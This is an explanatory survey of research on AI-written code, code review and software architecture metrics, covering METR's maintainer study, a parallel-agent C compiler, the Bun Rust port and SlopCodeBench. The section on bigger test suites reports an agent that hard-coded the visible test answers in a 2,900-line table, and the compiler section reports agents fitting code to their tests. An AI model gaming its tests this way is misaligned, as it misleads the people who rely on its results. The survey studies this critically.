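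METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 changes, covering 95 of the 500 problems, and said whether they would accept each one or ask for revisions. The changes came from five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good fixes. This happened on only one of 27 problems.

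The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. They did not know who or what had written any of the changes. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so two competent reviewers can easily disagree about the same change. Many of the disagreements were probably minor, because the maintainers rated the human fixes 90% of the way to acceptable on average.

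Maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's changes on 34% of the problems, its adjusted score was 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, and the unadjusted ones were 34.9 points below. The unadjusted figures imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

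The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes:

- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke something else in the program.
- The change did not properly solve the problem, even though it passed the tests.

The reasons for rejection varied between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many more changes passed the tests and were rejected only for poor code. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's improvement came from better code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

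METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work in response to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with code quality. The conditions were somewhat artificial, as the problems were old and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

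The adjustment also depends on only 47 human fixes, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 17 and 30 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be substantial even at the lower end, at least for these models, but the newest dates from 2025 and current ones may well do better.

The study is good evidence that reviewers object to things that tests don't measure, but it provides little evidence about how well they judge architecture. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, while those in an earlier METR comparison changed over 500. A maintainer reading 17 lines can notice an ignored convention, but so small a change usually contains little design to judge. The study also didn't examine what a program would be like after its maintainers had accepted a thousand such changes.

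### Reviewing what AI writes

AI agents now produce changes much faster than people can read them. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 programmers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 people there. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. One interviewee expected automated review of the details to allow "much richer higher-level review".

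The same survey suggests that judging design has become harder. Of the respondents, 60% said oversized changes had become more common since AI started writing code, and 13% said less common. While 47% said they more often fell short of the thorough review they wanted to do, 19% said less often. Code authors also discussed designs with reviewers less before submitting code. Duplication may also have increased, as 39% said they more often saw code that reimplemented something the program already had and 26% said less often, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. Respondents reported no overall change in how often code broke the project's conventions.

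Some interviewees described failures in how a change interacted with the rest of the code or with other changes. An AI-written fix to an email program solved the reported problem but would have broken the way almost everyone views their mail, and the team noticed only after merging it. Another team had several interdependent changes under review at once, so no one could know what merging any of them would do.

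These are people's impressions, and the results include only 9% of those invited. The belief that reviewers now concentrate on design would be more convincing with evidence from their review comments.

Two other studies from the autumn of 2026 suggest that reviewers keep similar standards for AI-written code but may give each change less attention. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones, but their technical reasons for stopping a review were much the same for both. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter in open-source AI projects. As AI use rose, the share of changes that another person had formally reviewed tended to fall, as did the number of human comments per thousand lines.

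In that study, the review rate for AI-written changes was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower than for other changes. The gap disappeared when the data was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably explain much of it. For those the paper calls "fleet operators", the share of changes reviewed fell below 30%. AI-written code can also take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human code.

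In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code. Most said it made their reviews better and faster. But those who used AI found it no easier to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 54% said its comments missed important issues at least half the time.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of changes to the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Three AI reviewers had access to the full project and the same changes that people had reviewed. The best of them raised 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised, and the worst raised 1.3%. Of the human comments, 24.6% were about something missing and 2.8% were about formatting. Of the AI comments, 5.4% were about something missing and 19.0% were about formatting.

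The recovery figures are low, but they count only exact matches with human concerns, and a second person might not match many of them either. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes that other maintainers had accepted. An AI reviewer could also raise valid points that the humans missed. The difference in topics is more informative. To notice that something is missing, a reviewer needs to know what the whole project requires, just as a reader has to remember what a novelist set up earlier to notice that it was dropped.

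### Whether architecture belongs in code review

If reviewers rarely discuss architecture, perhaps someone should judge it outside the review of single changes. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that people should stop reviewing every change. In Monperrus's view, coding agents can read the full program, its tests and its history, then fix the faults they find, while people can't keep up with the volume of AI-written code, so their approval becomes a formality. Agents would approve routine changes, and people would review high-risk changes, new architectural choices and code where the law requires a named person to be responsible. Programmers would then move from inspecting lines to "system-level judgment".

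Much of the evidence for this is the rising share of SWE-bench problems that agents solve, but METR's study found that share to be a poor guide to what maintainers would accept. Still, Monperrus is right that requiring human approval does not guarantee that anyone examines the change carefully.

A bigger difficulty is deciding which changes involve an architectural choice. In the online shop example, the third tax function would count as routine, and an agent would approve it. Architecture erosion consists largely of changes like this. Even human reviewers may not always recognise when a change affects the design. Li and colleagues guess that this is why, in many of the discussions they read, reviewers treated architectural problems as bug fixes. If they are right, a system that sends only the obvious cases to people could miss many of the ones that matter. The agent could search the whole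 program for similar functions much more thoroughly than a busy colleague can. That would catch duplicates, but someone would still have to decide whether the three modules should share code.

Zietsman (2026) proposes nearly the opposite division of labour. Programmers would first write precise examples of what the code should do, and automated tests would check the code against them. AI reviewers would handle only what the tests can't express, mainly structure and architecture. Zietsman argues that without a separate statement of what the code is for, an AI reviewer only checks the code against itself and may miss the same problems as the model that wrote it.

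Zietsman planted bugs in small functions and asked AI models to find them without any specification. Claude found all five textbook errors every time. Results were much worse for bugs that broke specialist rules. One function accepted a medical code as a patient's main diagnosis against the official rules, and four AI tools, run five times each, all missed this. Another function mixed up the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude asserted that the wrong figures were correct. Tests written for these rules caught every bug, though Zietsman acknowledges that they had an unfair advantage because they were designed for exactly those bugs.

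The experiments tested whether reviewers catch faulty behaviour, so they are not evidence that AI reviewers would be good at judging architecture. Zietsman's argument about missing specifications applies to architecture too, because a reviewer can't tell that a change breaks the intended design unless someone has written the design down or the reviewer already knows it. Monperrus suggests having several independent agents agree before approving a change, but this would not solve the problem, since all four tools missed the medical rule.

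Another option is to settle the design before anyone writes the code. The company Mäntylä and Lassenius studied did this, and its reviewers still found functions in the wrong modules, so early design review is useful but reviewers still need to look at the code. The company Newman and colleagues studied is moving in the other direction. AI makes it easy to try out a design by building it, and one manager's team now puts the design and the code in the same pull request, with a document explaining the plan. In the survey, people found that giving reviewers more information about the author's intent was among the most helpful remedies.

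It may also be worth having people read changes even if they miss most design problems, because that is how they learn the system. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product". A chief architect who never reads changes may find it hard to make the system-level judgments that Monperrus wants to leave to people. It is unclear how much review still helps people understand the program, since 43% of respondents said it had become less valuable for this and 38% disagreed. Monperrus suggests that agents could write explanations and summaries instead, but admits that teams would lose some informal exchange of knowledge.

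Kamalı and colleagues want people to keep making the important decisions. They also want to connect the stages of review, so that reviewers know the reasons for a change and future authors learn from past reviews. They have not yet tested this proposal, but it addresses a weakness of reviewing changes one at a time. A reviewer who knows why two earlier programmers copied the tax function can make a much better decision about the third copy.

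On the evidence so far, reviewers of single changes can enforce a design they know, and authors usually fix the violations reviewers point out. But reviewers may never consider whether the design still suits the program, because nobody has submitted the design itself as a change. Someone has to set aside time to examine that. Researchers could test Monperrus's proposal directly by taking similar projects, replacing human review of routine changes with periodic reviews of the whole architecture in half of them, and measuring a few years later how long it takes to add the same feature to each.

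## A C compiler written by parallel AI agents

In February 2026 Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, published a review of the code and overall design of a large C compiler written by AI agents. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had set 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write it, and described the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* less than two weeks before the review.

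A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. It usually works in stages. A parser works out the structure of the code, and the compiler converts this into an intermediate representation, a simplified form that isn't tied to any one processor. An optimiser rewrites this form to make the program faster, and a code generator turns it into instructions for a particular type of processor. A mistake at any stage can produce a program that runs but gives wrong answers.

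The agents worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code without internet access. Their compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families (x86, ARM and RISC-V).

### Dividing the work without a manager

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in one session after another. Each session began with no memory of the last, so the agents kept notes on their progress. An agent claimed a task, such as parsing "if" statements, by adding a small file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and deleted its task file.

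No agent handed out work or kept track of the overall goals. Each agent usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. But Carlini gave a few agents standing jobs. One merged duplicate code, which models often write, and another criticised the design from the viewpoint of a Rust developer and restructured the program.

Carlini put most of the human effort into the tests because he thought the agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were even slightly wrong. Early on, the agents worked through large collections of small C programs, including the "torture tests" for GCC, the standard free C compiler. Hundreds of tests were failing for unrelated reasons, so each agent could fix a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

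This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because building it is a single huge test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the selected files. If it broke, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

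Even after this, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. If GCC compiles nine files in ten, the other compiler will compile a file that fails on its own in one build out of ten, but both files of a particular pair in only about one build out of a hundred. Carlini needed a separate search to find these pairs.

Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke working code, even after Carlini added automated checks to stop agents from submitting such changes. The agents also failed to write a usable generator for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Its output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. A better design might have made the same model's changes safer, but the experiment can't show whether the model or the design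 caused the problems.

### What a compiler designer saw

Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, was impressed by how coherent the program was. The first major batch of code already contained the basic architecture, with the stages that compilers normally have, and design documents described each major part. The intermediate representation would look familiar to anyone who had worked on LLVM. Lattner compared the compiler to a "competent textbook implementation" that a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project, and saw nothing novel in it.

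The agents were probably able to work without a manager largely because decades of compiler engineering had already settled which stages a compiler needs and what passes between them. This left the agents fewer interfaces to invent. A program without such a well-known design would be a harder test.

Lattner also found three groups of flaws, which suggested that the agents had aimed at passing the tests more than at building general tools:

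- The code generator was a "toy". The optimiser worked by reading back assembly text (the written form of processor instructions) instead of using an intermediate representation, and the code generators for different processors were poorly organised.
- The parser recovered badly from errors and got some unusual cases wrong.
- The compiler seemed not to read system headers, the files that describe the functions an operating system provides. Lattner thought it had built-in substitutes for whatever its tests needed.

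Lattner considered the last flaw the most serious and took it as a sign that the compiler would not work well on code outside its tests. The project's reported bugs seemed to confirm this.

### Which flaws more tests could have caught

Tests can catch much of the compiler's trouble with invalid programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) ran the compiler on its own collection of tests. The compiler passed 45 of 46 simple tests and 249 of 299 harder ones, though 150 of the harder ones came from the torture tests, which the agents had already worked with. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The torture tests check only that valid programs work, so a compiler could pass them all without being able to reject invalid ones.

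The problem with headers depended more on the computer than on the program being compiled. On some newer versions of Linux, the compiler could not compile even a program that prints a greeting. In *Fix #1*, a proposed change to the code, figitaki (2026) traced this to a fixed list of folders. The compiler looked for certain headers only where GCC versions 10 to 14 keep them, and those systems had version 15 or later. The error message showed that the compiler had opened a system header and failed on a second header that the first required. So Lattner was wrong that the compiler does not read system headers, but right that it relied on hard-coded details.

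The proposed fix was to add the folders for versions 15 and 16. One reviewer, using an AI tool, approved it as a "clean, minimal, low-risk change". That was accurate, but the compiler would presumably fail again when version 17 arrived. Other commenters quickly objected that the folders would still be wrong on ARM computers and some other versions of Linux. figitaki had already suggested detecting the installed version, a sturdier but larger change. So people looking at one small change can notice a design flaw when the change repeats it.

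The speed of the compiled programs is also easy to measure. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, compared the agents' compiler with GCC on eight standard benchmark programs. Programs built with the agents' compiler had over 70% lower performance on average. For one memory lookup that GCC handles in a single instruction, the agents' compiler produced a chain of nine.

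A benchmark can show that the code is slow, but a reviewer needs to know how compilers grow to see why the design makes this hard to fix. Compilers gain optimisations and support for new processors over many years. An optimisation on the intermediate representation can serve every processor, while one that looks for patterns in x86 assembly text can't be reused for ARM. The text also omits much of the information the compiler had earlier, such as which calculation produced a value, so the optimiser has to work it out again.

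Someone reviewing only the part that reads assembly text could check whether each pattern was safe, and might well find mistakes, but would have little reason to ask whether that part should exist, since its output can be correct. Similarly, each code generator may look reasonable to someone who has not compared it with the others. No test of the compiled programs would reveal this poor organisation, because a well-organised compiler could produce the same instructions. It creates extra work when someone adds support for a fourth processor or a new optimisation, and automated metrics are an attempt to predict that work.

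### Did the compiler work beyond its tests?

John Regehr tested Lattner's prediction fairly directly with Csmith and YARPGen, tools from his research group that find compiler bugs by generating random C programs. According to Regehr (2026), the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs in an earlier trial. Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix it, with GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, tests on about 200,000 more programs from each tool revealed no errors. If even one program in 50,000 had still failed, a run of that size would probably have produced about four failures.

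That is good evidence against the stronger version of Lattner's prediction. Regehr had thought the compiler might be so specialised to its tests that its architecture could not handle C in general, but this was false for the kinds of program the tools write. The weaker version held up, since a compiler that had passed 99% of most test suites was getting up to one in seven of these programs wrong.

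The compiler may still have bugs that the clean runs missed. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), the paper that introduced YARPGen, explains that random program generators like it stop finding bugs because their biases keep them from testing parts of the compiler. After Csmith had apparently found everything it could in GCC and LLVM, other methods found many more bugs.

Regehr also declined to judge whether the fixes were good, beyond saying that they seemed to work. Codex's descriptions hint at why that matters. Two of the 11 bugs came from the same interface mismatch, in which a function returned how a number was stored and the code calling it treated that as the number's C type. Codex fixed the two places in separate changes. Each fix would look sensible to someone reviewing it alone, but a reviewer who saw both might check every other use of the function, or rename it to prevent the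 mistake.

### Why a bigger test suite is not always enough

Zhao and colleagues also studied how well test results reflect the quality of whole programs. They gave agents 30 large tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, which the written instructions also required.

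On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for selecting, joining and grouping data. In one case the program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had created. So tests can expose some structural faults if they combine the parts. Across the tasks, the gap between visible and hidden scores tended to grow with program size. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

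Giving agents some of the combined tests cut the average gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened the gap by 25 points on a C compiler task. Zhao and colleagues think the agents could not satisfy so many tests with conflicting requirements for closely connected code.

One agent on the compiler task stored the right answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the automated search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate tricks like this, although they call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", which makes such tricks sound typical. Most failures came from features that did not work together or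 from unusual cases.

### Porting a program that already works

Carlini's agents could learn from GCC what a compiled program should do, but not how to organise their own code. A port, which moves an existing program into another language, can have a standard for both. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

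Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig and had repeated memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler can catch. Sumner decided to keep the architecture and translate the code to Rust almost mechanically, leaving improvements for later. Up to 64 copies of Claude, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, did the work in 11 days for about $165,000. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others compared it with the original.

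This makes local checks much more powerful. A reviewer can compare each new file with an old one that already worked with its neighbours. If every file behaves as its original did, the whole program should too, so nobody has to design the interfaces again. The tests also carried over because they were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version of Bun only after it passed the tests on every platform.

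The method had trouble where Zig and Rust differ. Bun's Zig code was effectively one unit, but Sumner wanted about 100 units in Rust so that it would compile faster. Rust does not allow circular dependencies between such units, and the old code had many. Agents had to decide where the interdependent code should go, without the old program as a guide, and the reorganisation exposed about 16,000 compiler errors.

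Some faults also got past both the reviewers and the tests. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one place, the Zig program did necessary work inside an assertion, a check that something is true. The Rust assertion is left out of the released version, so the work was no longer done. This would be easy to miss when comparing the two files side by side. In another place, an agent left in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects were large enough to hit the new limit.

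In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, reasonably asks why, if the tests missed so many bugs in the Zig version, anyone should trust them with a million new lines. The regressions partly support his doubt. But the immediate aim of a port is to be no worse than the old program, which is easier to establish than correctness. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig release, and says hardly anyone noticed when Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to it in June 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy of Claude Code.

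Kelley also considered the old code badly made, describing "hacks on top of hacks" and misuse of assertions. If that is right, a faithful port would preserve its flaws, and Sumner's agents did copy at least one old counting error into Rust. Sumner sees the resemblance as an advantage, because people who understood the old code can understand the new. Both can be right, because even a poor design is easier to work on for people who already know it.

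Sumner plans to reorganise the code gradually into a more natural Rust style. The tests can still catch changes in behaviour, but the old files will become less useful for comparison, so the team will have to judge the new structure on its merits.

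## Metrics and automated rules for software architecture

Lattner could see that the code generators in Claude's C compiler were badly organised, a flaw that no test of the compiled programs would reveal. Few projects can get someone with that much experience to read the whole program, and the code keeps changing after the review. So software engineers have tried to write down parts of an expert's judgment as checks a computer can run. Some compute scores from how modules depend on each other, some compare the code with a diagram of the intended design, and some write tests that fail when a change breaks a design rule.

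### Scoring dependencies

An invoicing module that calls a tax module depends on it, so a change to the tax module can break the invoices. Martin (1994), in *OO Design Quality Metrics*, proposed scores for these dependencies in programs made of classes, which are units of code that combine data with operations on it. The instability of a module is

I = outgoing / (incoming + outgoing)

Here "outgoing" is the number of classes in the module that depend on classes elsewhere, and "incoming" is the number of classes elsewhere that depend on classes in the module. If I is 0, code elsewhere depends on the module but the module depends on no code elsewhere, so changing the module is risky. If I is 1, no code elsewhere depends on the module, so programmers can change it freely.

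Abstractness, A, is the share of the module's classes that are abstract, meaning that they name some operations and leave other classes to carry them out. Martin argued that a module with many dependents should be abstract, because programmers can then add new behaviour without editing it, and that a module with no dependents should be concrete. So A and I should add up to about 1, and the distance from this ideal is

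D = |A + I − 1|

Martin's example is a program that copies characters from a keyboard to a printer. In the first version, the Copy module calls the Keyboard and Printer modules directly. In the second version, the Copy module also contains two abstract classes, Reader and Writer. The copying code uses only those, and the Keyboard and Printer classes carry out their operations. Ignoring the few lines that start the program, the scores work out as follows:

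| Version | Module | Incoming | Outgoing | I | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Keyboard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First | Printer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Copy, Reader and Writer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Second | Keyboard | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Printer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average distance falls from 0.67 to 0.11, and the second version is easier to extend. Someone who wants to copy to a disk file can add a Disk class without changing Copy. But in the first version, the wrong modules get the bad scores. Martin considers Keyboard and Printer easy to reuse and Copy hard to reuse, yet Copy gets a perfect 0 and the other two get 1. The fault is in the relation between the modules, which a score for each module doesn't show.

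The scores can also favour a worse design. In the online shop with three copies of a tax calculation, the obvious fix is one ordinary tax module that invoices, refunds and reports use. That module would have three incoming dependencies, no outgoing ones and no abstract classes, so its distance D would be 1, the worst possible score. A team trying to minimise D would have a reason to keep the duplicates.

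Martin wrote that "a metric is not a god" and regarded the scores as a comparison with one pattern of design, which might not suit every program.

### Comparing the code with the diagram

Many teams have a diagram of their program, with boxes for the modules and arrows for the calls between them. According to Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, such diagrams are almost always inaccurate. Their tool compares a diagram with the code and sorts the arrows into three groups:

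- convergences, where the code contains calls that the diagram predicts
- divergences, where the code contains calls that the diagram does not predict
- absences, where the diagram predicts calls that the code does not contain

One developer used the tool to study how NetBSD, a version of the Unix operating system with about 250,000 lines of code, manages memory. The developer drew the modules that such a system usually has and wrote seven lines assigning files to them. For example, any file with "pager" in its name belonged to the Pager module. Another program had already extracted over 15,000 calls from the code. The tool took 20 seconds to compute and display the result, and the developer tried several versions of the comparison in an hour.

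The tool checks every call in the program, which no reviewer of a single change could do. It can check this global property one call at a time because the diagram shows, for each pair of modules, whether calls should exist. For every divergence, the tool also lists the functions and files involved as evidence.

A person still has to decide whether the code or the diagram is wrong. In NetBSD, the file system made calls to the Pager that the diagram did not show. The developer concluded that these were a deliberate optimisation, so the sensible response was to correct the diagram.

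Murphy and colleagues also tried the tool on a compiler that students at the University of Washington found hard to change. It showed unexpected dependencies between almost every pair of modules, which partly explained the trouble. A company's 6,000-line subsystem, by contrast, matched its design documents completely. That is good evidence that the programmers followed the design, but it is no evidence that the design was good.

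An engineer at Microsoft used the tool for four weeks before reorganising Excel, which had over a million lines of code. Assigning the code to modules took nearly 1,000 lines of instructions, so the method needs much more human work to give a detailed picture of a large program.

### Testing the architecture on every change

A comparison that someone runs only once goes out of date. In their 2017 book on software that has to keep changing, Neal Ford, Rebecca Parsons and Patrick Kua popularised running such checks automatically. They call the checks fitness functions, a term from evolutionary computing for a function that scores how close a candidate solution is to the goal. A fitness function might fail if the code that draws web pages calls the database directly, if two modules depend on each other in a circle, or if a page takes more than half a second to load. It runs with the program's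 other tests on every change, so a programmer who breaks a rule finds out the same day.

Automated checks address one weakness of human review, which is that reviewers get tired and forget what is in other modules. The architecture problems that came up most often in the OpenStack reviews were broken design rules, duplicated functions and circular dependencies. A program can look for all of these, at least roughly.

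Ford, Parsons and Kua also recommend testing some properties in combination, because two changes that are fine separately can conflict. Suppose a website passes its speed test by keeping copies of customer records in fast storage. It also passes a security test that requires up-to-date records, but that test is run with the fast storage switched off. With the storage on, the copies may be too old to pass the security test. Someone still has to think of the combinations worth testing.

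### Four systems built from one specification

Rules and scores are useful if the programs that do well on them are easier to change. This is hard to test because programs usually differ in what they do as well as in how well they are designed. Simula Research Laboratory in Norway avoided this problem when it needed a web system to keep track of its studies. According to *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, by Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, the laboratory invited 81 companies to bid, and 35 responded. It hired four, and each built the whole system from the same specification.

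*Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability* (Yamashita and Counsell, 2012) brings together what happened to the four systems. After the systems had been in use for about two years, Simula moved to a new web platform and had to change them. It hired six developers from companies in the Czech Republic and Poland. Each developer connected a system to a new data source, replaced its login, and added reports that users could customise. Each then repeated the tasks on a second system, which took about half as long, so the figures below cover only first attempts.

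| System | Price | Lines of code | Classes | Average hours | Defects introduced (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €25,370 | 7,937 | 63 | 83.6 | 15 |
| B | €51,860 | 14,549 | 162 | 130.8 | 21 |
| C | €18,020 | 7,208 | 24 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| D | €61,070 | 8,293 | 96 | 62.7 | 10 |

The cheapest system was the easiest to maintain. *Assessment of Software System Evolvability* (Anda, 2007) describes two assessments of all four systems, made before the maintenance work. One used structural metrics, such as the size of classes and the number of calls between unrelated classes. These metrics ranked D first because its classes were small and loosely connected, and C last because its classes were few, large and complicated.

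Two experienced Java consultants made the other assessment, working separately and choosing their own criteria. Their choices were very similar, eleven criteria in all, including simplicity, naming and whether the design suited the system. System A satisfied all eleven, D eight, B two and C one, counting half marks. Anda notes that most of these criteria are hard to measure automatically because they involve trade-offs. Many layers might suit a large program, for example, but the consultants thought B's design was far too elaborate for a small one.

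Yamashita and Counsell later used software to detect and count twelve kinds of code smells, which are patterns in code that often point to a design problem. Examples are a class that does too much ("God Class") and a function that mostly uses another class's data ("Feature Envy").

Four systems form six pairs, and a random ranking would order three of those pairs correctly on average. The last column compares each ranking with the hours the developers needed.

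| Basis for the ranking | Order, easiest to maintain first | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | C, D, A, B | – |
| Structural metrics | D, A, B, C | 3 of 6 |
| First expert | A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 |
| Second expert | A, D, B, C | 2 of 6 |
| Number of code smells | C, D, A, B | 6 of 6 |
| Code smells per line | B, C, D, A | 3 of 6 |
| Lines of code, fewest first | C, A, D, B | 5 of 6 |

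The metrics and the experts both rated C poorly and D well, so their ratings matched each other more closely than either matched the result. Counting smells gave exactly the right order, but counting lines did nearly as well. Seven of the twelve smells were strongly tied to class size, so the smell count was partly a measure of size. Dividing the count by length to correct for this made B look best, because B had so many lines.

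### How much the experiment can show

There were only six first attempts. The two developers who started with A took 57 and 110 hours, so its place behind D depends heavily on which developers worked on it. The second attempts suggest the opposite order. The developer who worked on A second logged 8.7 hours in its files, while the two who worked on D second logged 11.5 and 21.1. C was the quickest in both rounds.

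The experts also did better than the table suggests. They had said that small changes to C might be easy but that extending it significantly was unrealistic, and that D would be better for large extensions. The tasks were small or medium-sized, with the larger two taking about 26 hours each on average, so the experiment tested only their prediction about small changes, which was right. Their real mistake was in judging A, which its developers found confusing and prone to faults.

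The four designs may therefore have no single ranking. How easy a program is to change depends on the change, which the experts, unlike the metrics, could take into account.

In a short paper on the same systems, *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus (2012) compared a wider set of measures, including the Maintainability Index, which combines several traditional metrics into one score. The measures were inconsistent with each other. Only size and low cohesion, which means that the parts of a class have little to do with one another, were strongly associated with more maintenance effort. Sjøberg and his colleagues also warned that fixing the worst areas of the code can create problems for the system as a whole, and recommended checking the whole system after local improvements.

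In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues compared how well different measures explained the time developers spent on each of 298 modified files, after allowing for differences between developers, systems and rounds. The twelve code smells explained 36% of the variation, while file size without the smells explained 38%. File size and the number of changes together explained 58%, and adding the smells did not improve the result. After these adjustments, none of the twelve smells was linked to more effort.

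Adjusting for the number of changes may hide some of the harm done by bad design, however. If a badly designed file forces a developer to try several approaches, those attempts appear as extra changes, and the adjustment removes their effect. When only file size was held constant, Feature Envy was still linked to more effort, but the link was weak and, with twelve smells tested, could easily be due to chance.

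So the experiment is fairly good evidence that these smells add little warning beyond what file size already gives, but weak evidence that bad design is harmless. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, also found inconsistent results on whether smells have their own effect on measured effort. Many of the separate scores for novels similarly turned out to reflect much the same thing.

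Size is seriously limited as a guide to design because programmers rarely have several versions of the same program to compare. It was informative here because all four systems did the same job, so the longer ones used more code than they needed.

### Code that agents extend again and again

Many automated measures can track one program over time, which avoids the problem of comparing different programs. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses two of them to study what happens when AI agents keep extending their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint the agent gets new requirements and the code it wrote before, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the design. It never sees the tests or the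 quality scores.

In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python source code. Later the tool must also handle JavaScript and C++, then search by the structure of the code, then fix what it finds, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters details of Python throughout the program will have to rewrite much of it, which it could avoid by keeping the code for each language separate.

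The first measure is verbosity, the share of lines that are either duplicates or break one of 137 rules against wasteful code. The second is structural erosion, which measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in it. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten functions, each with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines. Each weighs 20, and the erosion is 0. An agent then keeps adding special cases to one of them until it has a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. That function now weighs 200 and the other nine weigh 180 together, so the erosion is 200/380, or 0.53.

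Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one eight-stage problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240. The model wrote nearly identical code for seven options and never moved the shared part into its own function. Across all runs, the average number of high-complexity functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, though it passed the tests for core requirements at 66.8% of checkpoints. Stronger models have come out since.

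Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. These projects had an average erosion of 0.34 and an average verbosity of 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in only 53% of the human projects, and each step added about a fifth as much erosion as an agent's checkpoint did.

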